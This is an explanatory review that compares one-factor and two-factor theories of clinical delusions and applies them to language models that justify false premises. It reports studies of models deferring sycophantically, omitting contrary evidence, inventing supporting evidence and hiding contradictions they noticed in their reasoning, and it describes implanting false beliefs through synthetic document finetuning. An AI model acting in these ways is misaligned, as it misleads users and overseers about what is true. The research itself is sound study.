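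A single patient who lacks the response but has no delusion is enough to refute the claim that a missing response always causes the delusion. But four such patients are too few to show much about how often it does. If half of all people with the missing response became deluded, the chance that none of the four would be deluded is about one in sixteen. If a quarter did, the chance is about one in three.

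Coltheart and colleagues make the same argument for other delusions, including mirrored-self misidentification, in which people believe that the person they see in the mirror is a stranger, and somatoparaphrenia, in which they believe that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else.

| Delusion | Proposed first factor | Similar abnormality without the delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Capgras | No larger response to familiar faces | Four patients with ventromedial damage |
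| Frégoli | Excessive response to all faces (conjecture) | A patient who experienced strangers' faces as highly familiar |
| Cotard | Weak response to everything (conjecture) | Patients with pure autonomic failure |
| Mirrored-self misidentification | Loss of knowledge of how mirrors work | Other patients with the same loss |
| Mirrored-self misidentification | Impaired face processing | Many people with prosopagnosia |
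| Alien control | Failure to match expected and actual feedback from movement | A patient who received no sensory feedback from movement |
| Somatoparaphrenia | Paralysis of the left arm | Many patients with left-sided paralysis |

The table has two rows for mirrored-self misidentification because two patients arrived at the same belief in different ways. The patient TH treated mirrors as windows. When an examiner held an object over TH's shoulder, where he could see it only in the mirror, TH repeatedly reached into or around the mirror to touch it. If a mirror is a window, the person TH sees in it must be someone else, standing on the other side. The patient FE had trouble processing faces, so the face in the mirror probably didn't match his memory of his own.

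Some comparisons in the table are better than others. Left-sided paralysis is common, and most people who have it know whose arm it is, so paralysis alone clearly doesn't produce somatoparaphrenia. For Frégoli and Cotard delusions, nobody had measured the patients' autonomic responses when Coltheart and colleagues drew up their list, so the comparison relies on a conjecture that deluded patients respond like the undeluded ones. The comparison for alien control is also doubtful, because a person with that delusion gets feedback from a movement but fails to recognise it as expected, whereas the comparison patient got no feedback at all. Only the first abnormality would suggest that someone else had moved the arm.

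### Corlett's objection to the control patients

Corlett, a psychiatry researcher who favours the prediction-error theory, found a 1994 paper by Tranel and Damasio that describes the same four ventromedial patients in more detail (Corlett, 2019). The patients lacked responses to almost all psychologically significant images, not only to familiar faces. Corlett argues that such a general abnormality could not produce the specific idea that one's wife is an impostor.

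This seriously weakens the comparison. The stranger hypothesis explains why Fred responds normally to most things but not to his wife. If he responded to nothing he saw, his wife would not stand out, and the idea that she was an impostor would not explain his lack of response to everything else. The four patients may not have developed the delusion because their abnormal data never suggested it, in which case their belief evaluation was not tested. Their condition is closer to the first factor that two-factor theorists propose for Cotard delusion.

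McKay replies in *Measles, Magic and Misidentifications* that Langdon and Coltheart had already discussed this difficulty in 2000 and turned to other cases they found more convincing. He adds that the theory does not depend on Capgras delusion alone. Corlett accepts that the theorists knew about the problem but asks why, 19 years later, they still based their argument on these four patients. He also asks for the missing control cases for Frégoli and Cotard delusions.

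Nie mentions a person, studied by Nora Breen and Mike Salzberg, whose anomalous experience was arguably similar to that of Capgras patients but who did not have the delusion. If the experiences were similar, this person is a more informative comparison than the four ventromedial patients, though this is only one case.

### Evidence for a second factor in the right frontal lobe

If patients with many different delusions share a failure of belief evaluation, they might also share damage to the same part of the brain. In a 2007 review, Coltheart found that studies of patients with Capgras and other delusions very often reported damage to the right frontal lobe. TH and FE, for example, did poorly on tests of the right hemisphere but normally on tests of the left, although the tests could not show where in the right hemisphere the problem was.

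Two-factor theorists have gradually narrowed down the brain area they link to belief evaluation. Davies and Coltheart referred to the right hemisphere in 2000, and later papers referred to the right frontal cortex and then to its lateral part, towards the side of the head. In 2018, Coltheart and colleagues studied belief and delusion by combining hypnosis with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to alter activity in a chosen part of the brain. They targeted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an upper region of the lateral part, and proposed that belief evaluation depends on it. Their conclusion, which McKay quotes, was more cautious about this region than about the right frontal cortex as a whole.

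Unlike surveys of brain damage, brain stimulation can in principle reveal causes. But accepting a suggestion under hypnosis is at best a brief imitation of a delusion that lasts for months despite other people's objections.

In *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, Coltheart and colleagues wrote that the four ventromedial patients had no damage to lateral regions of the right frontal lobe, and used this difference to explain why only the Capgras patients were deluded. But according to the 1994 paper, two of the four did have damage to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Corlett concludes that damage there is not enough to impair belief evaluation, and that this also undermines the 2018 study.

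McKay answers that claims about the dorsolateral region were recent and tentative, and that the region is so large and varied that even substantial damage might miss the circuits that evaluate beliefs. Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. Coltheart and colleagues also allow that damage elsewhere could impair belief evaluation by cutting off what the frontal region needs. If the location of damage doesn't settle whether belief evaluation is impaired, brain scans of individual patients will seldom count against the theory.

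McKay puts more weight on a 2017 study in which Darby and colleagues examined brain lesions that had caused delusions of misidentification. He takes it as compelling evidence that these delusions involve disruption of two networks, one for familiarity and one for belief evaluation. Corlett calls the work inconclusive and cites a commentary that McKay wrote with Furl.

Corlett also points out that a Capgras patient with impaired belief evaluation and a normal response to faces would show that the two factors can occur independently, but that nobody has found one. McKay compares asking for such a patient to asking for a measles patient who was never exposed to the virus. Nie (2019), in *Continuing commentary*, agrees that a Capgras patient like this would refute the theory, because one abnormality would have been enough to cause the delusion. The theory needs only people who have the first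 factor without the delusion. Nie adds that the theory does not require two separate injuries, since one injury could impair both functions, and one impairment could even contribute to the other.

### Patient AR and the weakened check

The best evidence that the second factor weakens belief evaluation without destroying it comes from AR, a woman whom Bisiach, Rusconi and Vallar described in 1991. A right-hemisphere stroke had paralysed her left arm, and she believed the arm was her mother's. An examiner ran ice water into her left ear, a standard test of balance. Afterwards she acknowledged the arm was her own, but two hours later the delusion was back.

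Imaging studies of other people show that cold water in the left ear activates the right hemisphere, including parts of the right frontal lobe. Coltheart and colleagues infer that the water briefly boosted AR's belief evaluation enough for her to reject the idea, which would mean the stroke had not destroyed this ability.

The water activates much of the right hemisphere, so it may instead have worked by temporarily changing how AR's arm felt to her, which would have weakened the abnormal data. A one-factor theorist could then explain her recovery without assuming any change in how she evaluated beliefs. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to measure both her sensation in the arm and her handling of unrelated evidence while the delusion was gone.

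Cognitive behavioural therapy provides other evidence that belief evaluation is only weakened. The therapist and patient look for alternative explanations together and check them. If a patient believes that someone has implanted a microchip, the two might find out whether surgeons could do this without a person noticing. Coltheart and colleagues argue that such therapy can help only if the patient can still respond to strong or persistent evidence.

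Patients with a weakened check on their beliefs need not be deluded about everything if only a constantly repeated signal can overcome that check. But Capgras patients should also respond too weakly to the faces of acquaintances, and they don't usually take even the ones they see often for impostors. Coltheart and colleagues can only suggest that the difference between the expected and actual response has to be very large before anyone thinks of an impostor, which would mean that the signal must be strong as well as persistent.

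### Whether the second factor is an abnormality

If many people lack the response without being deluded, something must distinguish them from Capgras patients, but it need not be an impairment. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2024) point out in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion, Again* that on a one-factor theory, the anomalous experience is the only abnormality involved, but it need not be sufficient for a delusion. Whether someone with the experience becomes deluded could depend on ordinary differences, such as how much they trust their own experience over what other people tell them.

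They were replying to Nie's 2023 paper, which argues that the experience leaves too much unexplained. Fred could explain his lack of response by supposing that he has had a stroke or that he no longer loves his wife. Both ideas are more plausible than an impostor and fit better with what his friends tell him. Nie therefore thinks that something else abnormal must explain why Fred believes in the impostor, though not necessarily the abnormality that two-factor theorists propose.

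Patients with delusions seem to have the general knowledge they need to reject them, but they don't apply it to their own case. When Young asked Capgras patients what they would think if he said that his own wife had been replaced, they often called the idea absurd. Young and Leafhead gave WI, a patient who believed that he was dead, the names of 30 famous people, 20 of whom had died. They asked him which were alive, and when and how the others had died. He did as well as eight people of similar age and education who had no delusion.

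Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof accept that this is irrational but think it is irrational in a familiar way. A woman in an abusive relationship may still believe that her partner respects her even though she sees that the facts are against it. Motives can also contribute. An explanation may bring relief after a distressing experience, and it may be easier to blame an impostor than one's own brain.

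They also compare delusions with conspiracy theories. People hold on to conspiracy theories despite contrary evidence, yet researchers usually explain these beliefs by normal differences in personality and thinking style. Nie replies that the two groups resist evidence in different ways. Conspiracy theorists treat contrary evidence as the conspirators' work, so their reasoning is unsound but coherent. Patients with delusions often recognise that the evidence contradicts their belief and still hold it.

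Nie's description conflicts with that of Coltheart and colleagues, who say that Capgras patients often explain away contrary evidence with confabulations. The two descriptions may fit different patients, or the same patient at different times. The difference matters for the comparison with language models, because a model that answers every objection with a coherent story behaves more like Nie's conspiracy theorist than like Nie's patient.

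Part of the dispute is over where to draw the line between normal and abnormal. Coltheart and colleagues discuss ten people, studied by McNally and Clancy, who believed that aliens had abducted them. All ten had woken up paralysed, with odd sensations and a feeling that creatures were in the room. These are symptoms of sleep paralysis, which many people experience without concluding that they were abducted. Coltheart and colleagues suggest that the second factor could be a readiness to accept "New Age" beliefs, which varies across the general population. By Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof's definition, such an ordinary difference is not a factor, so the two sides could accept the same explanation but disagree about whether it includes a second factor.

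Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof count belief formation as abnormal if it is much more resistant to rational correction than one would expect from the general population, given the same experiences. To apply this criterion, researchers would need to know how people in general respond to a sudden loss of feeling for a familiar face, which they can't learn from a handful of brain-damaged patients.

*One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion* (Nie, 2025) compares the evidence for the two theories. Skin-conductance studies support the first factor, and researchers have found that several candidates for the second are associated with delusions. One-factor theorists refer to a "profound" anomalous experience, but Nie knows of no physiological evidence that the experience is more profound than the missing skin-conductance response, or that patients reach the delusion by explaining it in a normal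 way. This gives the two-factor theory a modest advantage, though Nie acknowledges that an association does not show that a reasoning problem causes delusions.

### Reasoning biases in people with delusions

Maher defended his theory partly by pointing out that researchers had repeatedly failed to find faulty logic in people with schizophrenia. Later studies of how patients collect and use evidence did find differences. Nie relies on a review by McLean and colleagues that associates delusions with four biases: patients tend to reach conclusions on little evidence, readily accept weak explanations, give too little weight to evidence against a belief, and give too little weight to evidence for it.

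Researchers usually use coloured beads to study the tendency to jump to conclusions. They show someone two jars with different proportions of two colours, draw beads from one jar, and ask which jar the beads are coming from. Patients with delusions tend to decide after fewer beads than other people.

Deciding early can be reasonable. Suppose that one jar has 85 per cent red beads, the other has 15 per cent, and the beads are equally likely to come from either. After one red bead, the probability that they come from the mostly red jar is 85 per cent, and after a second it is about 97 per cent. Someone who decides at that point has good grounds, and waiting for ten beads is very cautious. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof cite the suggestion that patients' decisions in this task are closer to what Bayes' theorem prescribes than those of healthy people.

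They have three further objections. First, patients who jump to a conclusion are no more likely than others to stick to it, so this bias would not explain why a delusion lasts. Second, patients and healthy people differ most on neutral subjects, such as beads, while both groups jump to conclusions on emotionally charged ones, which would include whether one's wife is an impostor. Third, most of the evidence comes from people with schizophrenia, and the results for monothematic delusions are more mixed.

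Nie answers that many two-factor theorists abandoned the jumping-to-conclusions bias as a candidate for the second factor more than a decade ago. Some now favour a bias against disconfirming evidence, while Aimola Davies and colleagues favour an impairment of working memory or of the control processes that reasoning needs. Their evidence comes partly from patients who deny that they are paralysed.

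A bias against disconfirming evidence fits the persistence of delusions well, but it raises McKay's problem about timing. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof likewise ask why a Capgras patient with this bias would so easily give up the belief that the woman is his wife and then defend the new belief against all contrary evidence. If the bias develops only after the delusion, it can't help explain why the person adopted the delusion. A bias that protects only some beliefs would avoid the problem, but then theorists need to explain what determines which beliefs it protects.

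### From isolated beliefs to systematised delusions

Most of this evidence concerns monothematic delusions caused by brain damage, which are not the most common kind. In a World Health Organization study of 1,379 people in ten countries seeking help for signs of schizophrenia for the first time, about half had delusions of persecution or reference. Coltheart and colleagues leave open whether their theory applies to these delusions. One proposal is that the first factor in delusions of reference may be a faulty dopamine system that makes ordinary events seem important, but this has not been shown.

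Some delusions are old beliefs that the patient fails to give up. In anosognosia, a paralysed patient insists that he can move his arm, which was true until his stroke. The first factor cannot have suggested this belief, because he already held it. Coltheart and colleagues propose that the first factor is a deficit, such as loss of sensation, that deprives him of evidence of the paralysis. He can still see that the arm doesn't move when an examiner asks him to raise it, so a second factor must explain why he fails to learn from that. On this account, the first factor keeps correct information out instead of letting a false signal in, which extends the theory considerably.

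Patients with schizophrenia often have delusions about several unrelated topics. The mathematician John Nash expected to become Emperor of Antarctica, thought he was God's left foot, and gave his real name as Johann von Nassau. Coltheart and colleagues offer three speculative explanations for such cases. The patient may have several first factors at once. The patient's ability to evaluate beliefs may be so badly damaged that he or she accepts many odd ideas. Or the abnormal data may be ambiguous enough to suggest several explanations, and the patient may be unable to choose between them.

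These proposals explain why someone might have many delusions, but not why the delusions would fit together. The German judge Daniel Schreber believed that divine forces were preparing him for a sexual union with God, which would produce a new race of humans and restore the world to a lost state of blessedness. Each part of this story gives a reason for another part. Someone whose check let in every odd idea would be more likely to have a list of delusions like Nash's. To build a system like Schreber's, a person must still be able to draw inferences.

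Many patients with monothematic delusions do surprisingly little to follow up on their beliefs. People with Capgras delusion typically don't try to find out where the missing spouse has gone, although this would be urgent if the belief were true. Some patients do act on their delusions, occasionally with violence, and others may stay quiet to avoid going to hospital. Still, a man can defend the claim that his wife is an impostor without working out what it implies.

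Corlett's own work suggests a different approach to delusions with many themes. In patients with a first episode of psychosis, his group found abnormal prediction-error signals in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, whatever the delusions were about, and these signals were associated with the severity of the delusions. He asks two-factor theorists whether this is the first factor or the second, since the signal is abnormal, as the first factor should be, but seems to involve updating beliefs, as the second should. He has offered to test patients with monothematic delusions on the same learning tasks, with preregistered predictions. Such a study could show whether isolated and systematised delusions share a disturbance, but measuring how strongly patients hold a belief would not be enough to explain how they build it into a system.

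## What the theories predict for language models

To test either theory on a language model, researchers must first decide what would count as each factor. Unlike researchers who study patients, they can choose the false signal and present it repeatedly under different conditions.

### Three candidates for the first factor

The simplest candidate for the first factor is a false premise in the prompt, such as the user's assumption that glass flows. The premise introduces a false idea and determines its content, as a first factor should. But it isn't an abnormality of the model, which receives it like any other text. If a factor must be an abnormality, as Sullivan-Bissett argues, a model that accepts the premise has at most one factor, the failed check.

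A false association in the weights is a better match. Researchers can create one by training a model further on invented articles and textbook passages that treat a false claim as true, a method called synthetic document finetuning. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model is abnormal compared with the same model before the training. However, any check would now draw on information that includes the falsehood. The model could still catch the error, but only through other things it has stored about ovens and cakes.

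The third candidate is a disturbance of the activations. In concept injection, an experimenter adds the activation pattern of a chosen concept to a model while it runs. This is the closest match to Fred's stroke, because the signal arises inside the system and nobody has stated anything false. The model also has to add more than it does when a prompt contains a false premise, which is a complete claim it can simply endorse. The pattern for "bread" is not a claim, so any false statement about it needs content from elsewhere.

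### Three ways a check could fail

Suppose a model's weights contain the information that glass does not flow. When someone asks why glass flows, the model might fail to retrieve this information, or it might retrieve it but give it too little influence on the answer. The model might also use the information to reject the premise internally, yet leave it out of the answer.

Language models often fail to retrieve facts they have encoded. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. With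 reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Coltheart and colleagues similarly describe Capgras patients as people who "do not efficiently use the right subset of background beliefs".

A model may sometimes not start checking whether a premise is supported. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave four models word problems and added an invented premise to each question. One question asked for a total in dollars when the problem contained no prices. With the useless premise that Jones was born in Ohio, the model answered that it had no financial information. With the premise that Jones sold each item for $3, it answered $42 and did not mention that the price was missing from the problem. Across the four models, usable premises lowered the rate of objections about missing information by 8 to 30 percentage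 points. The models seem to check for missing information more readily than for unsupported claims.

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), models had to report whether a letter matched the one a fixed number of places earlier. They often reported a match when the same letter had appeared at the wrong distance. In the two-place version, a classifier that read the models' activations could identify a median of 95 per cent of these errors as near-misses. The models had computed where the letter was but gave that information little weight in their answers. *IRB* (2026) reports something similar for false premises. Even models that could identify a premise as false tended to attempt an answer when a search system supplied relevant documents. They did better when the documents were irrelevant, apparently because they relied on their own knowledge instead.

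*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li et al., 2025) found that some models identified a contradiction in the chain of thought but left it out of the answer. The two-factor theory has no good counterpart for this, because a man who had worked out that the woman was his wife and still called her an impostor would be pretending rather than deluded. If most false justifications arise in this way, the theory does not explain them.

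### A worked example with invented numbers

The comparative form of Bayes' theorem, which Coltheart and colleagues applied to Fred, also works for a prompt. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that, given everything the model has stored, a claim has a 2 per cent chance of being true, and that a user is five times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. With T for "the claim is true", F for "the claim is false" and A for the user's assertion:

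P(T | A) / P(F | A) = [0.02 / 0.98] × 5 ≈ 0.10

That is a probability of about 9 per cent. A sound reasoner should become a little more confident in the user's claim but still treat it as very probably false.

A reasoner that ignored the prior would compare only how well each hypothesis explains the assertion. This is the extreme form of McKay's bias towards explanatory adequacy, and it would result in a probability of 5 / (5 + 1), or about 83 per cent. A reasoner with the opposite bias would ignore the assertion and stay at the prior of 2 per cent.

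A user's word is much weaker evidence than Fred's missing response, so it takes a much larger bias to produce a false belief. A bias of 0.02, which was enough to convince Fred, would raise the probability here only to about 13 per cent. The probability would pass 50 per cent only with a bias of about 0.31. A model that accepts very implausible premises on a user's word alone would therefore weigh the evidence less soundly than McKay's patient.

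Repeating a claim adds little evidence, but a reasoner that treated every repetition as an independent report would multiply the odds by five each time. Its probability for the claim would reach about 34 per cent after two assertions and 72 per cent after three. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a case that resembles this. A model correctly denied that swimming straight after eating causes dangerous stomach cramps, maintained its denial through three rounds of pushback, and endorsed the claim on the fifth turn. However, a tendency to placate the user would produce the same transcript, so the example doesn't show how the model weighed the repetitions.

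*BASIL* (2025) applies this kind of calculation to language models by comparing a model's uncertainty about a claim when nobody endorses it, when a third party does, and when the user does. It measures the change in log odds, the logarithm of the odds. In the example above, the log odds rise by about 1.6 for the sound reasoner and about 5.5 for the reasoner that ignores the prior. If they rise more when the user endorses the claim than when the third party does, the extra rise is excessive unless the user is better informed than the third party.

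### A reversal between patients and models

Fred trusts an internal signal over what other people tell him. A model that explains why glass flows does the opposite, giving the user's false premise more weight than its own stored knowledge.

The two-factor theory is hard to apply unchanged to language models. A model with Coltheart and colleagues' second factor would disregard the user's word, stay near 2 per cent in the worked example and be unusually hard to mislead. McKay's version predicts that the model will accept the premise, but also that the user could undo the error just by retracting the premise. It therefore can't easily explain a model that keeps defending the premise after the user has retracted it.

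The reversal disappears when the falsehood comes from the weights or the activations. A user who objects is then giving outside evidence against an internal signal, as Fred's friends do. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against claims they had trained into the first. The first model often argued back and cited details from the invented background to the claim. Such experiments test Coltheart and colleagues' theory more fairly than experiments with misleading questions.

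### Six predictions

If the two-factor theory holds for language models, a model that justifies a falsehood should behave in the following ways.

1. The model rejects the same false input when a separable check is working. This corresponds to the comparison with the ventromedial patients. It would count against the theory if no change to the check affected the outcome, or if every effective change also stopped the model from accepting true information. Li and colleagues put errors into maths problems and found that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, pointed them out in 4.0 per cent of cases unprompted and in 74.2 per cent when told to look for them. This fits the prediction, but it suggests an intact check that the model seldom ran, not a damaged one.

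2. The content of the error follows the signal. Different false inputs should produce different errors even if the same check has failed, so a stock error that appeared whatever the input would count against the theory. For a premise in a prompt, this is almost guaranteed, because the premise states the error. Signals in the weights or activations allow a better test, especially on questions that don't mention the false claim. Slocum and colleagues, for example, asked their models to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run.

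3. A failed check affects many topics. Coltheart and colleagues hold that all delusions share the same second factor, so a model that lets one falsehood stand should also be worse at rejecting unrelated ones of similar plausibility. Normal performance on everything else would count against this. The effect could be modest. McKay points out that a patient who could not update at all would fail to notice a change in the weather, and there is no evidence that deluded patients are like that.

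4. The error survives counter-evidence. It would count against the theory if the model dropped the claim at the first good objection. Slocum and colleagues found that claims they had only put in the prompt often collapsed during a debate, while claims they had trained in mostly survived unless they contradicted basic knowledge. Survival is necessary but not sufficient, since Gershman showed that a sound reasoner can also defend a false belief for a long time.

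5. The error ends when the signal is removed. If a weakened check fails only against a constantly repeated signal, it should recover once the signal stops, so an error that outlasted its source would count against the theory. Starting a new conversation is not a useful test for a false premise, because the model normally keeps nothing from the old one. A better test deletes the premise but leaves the model's own justification in the context. The prediction is less secure than the others, because a patient who cannot revise beliefs might keep one after its cause had gone.

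6. Reasoning on other matters stays sound. A general decline in arithmetic or comprehension would suggest broad damage. To test this alongside the third prediction, researchers have to measure the ability to draw conclusions separately from the ability to reject falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, did something close to this. Models trained on documents about one false fact scored about as well as before on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but they became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. That is the expected combination, although the training method may have caused the damage whether or not the fact was false.

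Maher's one-factor theory also predicts that the content will follow the signal and that other reasoning will stay sound, and it is consistent with errors that persist while the signal does. The one-factor and two-factor theories differ over whether a check can fail independently of the signal and whether its failure spreads to other topics. If models that accept a false input evaluate all other claims normally, the one-factor theory is the simpler explanation.

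### Four rival explanations

A model could also justify a false premise for reasons unrelated to either theory. Each explanation implies a different way to correct the error.

| Explanation | What should remove the error |
|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Giving the model the missing fact |
| Sycophancy | Hiding the answer from the user, or attributing the claim to someone else |
| Cooperative role-play | Asking what is actually true, or telling the model to reject unsupported premises |
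| Consistency with its own text | Deleting what the model has already written |
| Failed check | Restoring the check and leaving everything else the same |

Lack of knowledge is the easiest to rule out. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) includes a dataset of replies that agree with false claims, limited to facts that a model judges correctly, because agreement might otherwise come from ignorance. A single direct question may not be enough, though, because Calderon and colleagues show that a model can know a fact but fail to recall it when the question is worded in a particular way.

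Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models do this to gain the user's approval. They took multiple-choice questions that four leading models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models often switched to the wrong answer no matter who made the claim, and they followed apparently credible sources more often than the user. The user's false claim had about as much effect when the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer.

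These results suggest that models treat a user's claim as testimony and give it too much weight, which is close to McKay's second factor. However, they count against the idea of a separate check. Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two smaller models. The models deferred less, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from experts and reference works. Differences between the leading models followed the same pattern. In a test where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may be less likely to change its answer in general, rather than better at checking claims.

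On the role-play explanation, a model that justifies a false premise is not malfunctioning. People often use presuppositions to convey new information, as *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) points out. Someone who says "my sister is visiting" expects the listener to accept that the speaker has a sister. Madiraju concedes that $42 may be a legitimate answer to a conditional question, since nobody told the models to reject premises. A model that is only playing along should be able to say where the premise came from. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, the ordinary version of Qwen3-8B did so almost every time it went along with a false fact in its prompt. But some of Madiraju's models wrote that "the passage states" a premise that appeared only in the question, a mistake that playing along does not require.

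The remaining rival explanation is that a model continues whatever it has already written. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, read 240 responses in which two models had supported a false claim. In 57 per cent, the reasoning expressed some uncertainty. In 82 per cent of those cases, the model made small errors while gathering support, which led to a coherent but false conclusion. The researchers suspect both sycophancy and a reluctance to backtrack, but their data cannot separate the two.

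Madiraju tested one small model in an experiment where sycophancy could play little part, because no user asserted the falsehood. He altered or deleted one intermediate number in the model's chain of thought. When he deleted a number near the end, the model still reached the correct answer 97.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent when he replaced it with a wrong one. Across all positions, the model flagged the wrong number only 34 per cent of the time. Lack of knowledge does not explain this well either, because the problem contained what the model needed to check the number.

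The two remaining explanations are a failed check and the model's tendency to continue its own text. A researcher could tell these apart by showing the model the same wrong number in a solution labelled as someone else's. If the model caught the error there, its check would be working, and it would have missed the error before because the number was in its own reasoning. If it missed the error in both places, a failed check would be the more likely explanation.

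## Experiments on how models answer and justify false premises

If a model goes along with a falsehood that it would reject when asked directly, that lapse needs an explanation. Sathyanathan and colleagues compared direct and loaded requests using about 13,000 true and false claims. Most came from a game in which people wrote tricky claims about Wikipedia articles, and the rest concerned health and science. The researchers turned each claim into five requests that took it for granted with increasing force.

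One of the false claims is that the Great Sphinx of Giza stands east of the Nile. In the neutral request, the user asks whether this is true. In a mild version, the user says they have heard it and would like to know more, and in a firmer one, the user calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence. In the fourth, the user refers to credible sources and wants help with an article confirming the claim. In the fifth, the user demands a report that confirms it.

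Six models answered these requests, once with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and once with reasoning on. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the six, also classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or taking no side. On 397 replies that people had also labelled, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.93. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model disputed.

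| Model | Neutral question, reasoning off | Neutral question, reasoning on | Demand for a report, reasoning off | Demand for a report, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7 | 78.8 | 15.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.7 | 80.0 | 36.5 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.2 | 78.9 | 46.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 79.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7 | 84.7 | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 58.8 |

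Even when asked neutrally, the models failed to dispute 15 to 27 per cent of the false claims. Lack of knowledge could explain these misses, because the neutral question assumes nothing. It can't explain why the models disputed even fewer claims when told to write a report confirming them. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro disputed 84.0 per cent of false claims when asked neutrally and 58.8 per cent when told to write the report. So for about a quarter of the false claims, it had the information to object but didn't use it. For GPT-OSS 20B, the share was almost half.

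A model that writes a report on demand may only be following instructions, which is the role-play explanation, so the milder requests are a fairer test. When the user merely called a claim widely accepted and asked for evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro disputed 76.4 per cent of false claims and GPT-OSS 20B disputed 63.4 per cent. Both still left some false claims undisputed, though fewer than under the stronger requests. Averaged over all five strengths of request, models with reasoning on left 26 to 42 per cent of false claims undisputed. This figure includes replies that took no side, so the share of false claims the models endorsed was lower.

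Stronger wording also made the models agree more often with true claims. GPT-OSS 20B affirmed 63.8 per cent of true claims when asked neutrally and 81.2 per cent when told to write a report. In the report condition it also left 70.4 per cent of false claims undisputed, so it treated true and false claims similarly. A model that gave the user's word too much weight, as McKay's version of the second factor predicts, would behave this way, but so would a sycophantic model.

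Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. In five of the six models, it helped more when the prompt demanded a report than when it asked a neutral question. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 13.5 points with the demand and 1.1 points with the neutral question. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model use what it already knew, which fits the prediction that a working check can stop the error. A general increase in scepticism could produce a similar pattern, and Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on true claims did fall from 76.8 to 69.8 per cent when it reasoned. But GPT-OSS 20B became more accurate on both true and false claims, which scepticism alone would not explain.

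### What the reasoning contained when models failed

The researchers read 240 failures by hand, 30 from each of GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B at each of the four non-neutral strengths. About 137 of these replies (57 per cent) expressed uncertainty. The 82 per cent with small errors that spread seems to be a share of those 137, not of all 240. That would be about 112 replies, just under half the sample.

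The next two percentages appear to refer to all 240 replies. In 43 per cent (about 103), the model picked out supporting evidence, omitted contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12 per cent (29), it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report. The two groups presumably overlap.

All 240 replies were failures, so the percentages are limited evidence of why models fail. If models voice uncertainty just as often before they correctly reject a claim, the 57 per cent does not help explain why these replies went wrong.

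Selective evidence is hard to catch because every statement in a misleading answer can be true. Glass does lack a crystal structure, and this makes the story about flowing windows more convincing. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output. All of them tested for invented content, but only 18 per cent tested for omissions. Most would therefore miss a misleading justification built from true facts.

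Omitting contrary evidence resembles the bias against disconfirming evidence that some theorists propose as the second factor. The comparison holds only if the evidence had too little influence on the model's conclusion. If the model recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false, it evaluated the claim correctly but did not report this in its reply. The percentages do not distinguish between these cases.

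### Knowing the facts and rejecting the premise

Apple builds a small language model into its devices and lets outside developers use it. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, gave this model 110 questions with false premises, such as ones about things that don't exist, and 150 answerable questions as controls. They counted a reply to a false-premise question as a confabulation if it supplied an answer with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. The model confabulated on 76 of the false-premise questions (69.1 per cent) and declined or challenged the premise in the rest. It refused only one of the controls (0.7 per cent).

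The researchers asked three other models of similar size the same questions and measured how often each model was confidently wrong about ordinary facts.

| Model | Confidently wrong on ordinary facts | Confabulated on false premises |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 67.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.0% | 26.4% |
| Ministral-3B | 54.3% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.7% | 12.7% |

Apple's model and Gemma were about equally bad at ordinary facts, but Apple's was far more likely to accept a false premise. Ministral got more facts wrong than Llama but still rejected more false premises. Lack of knowledge therefore can't fully explain why models accept false premises, and the pattern is consistent with a check that is partly separate from stored facts. But the comparison covers only four models, which differ in many other ways. For example, Apple's model ran on the device with a constrained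 output format, while the others ran through a hosted service.

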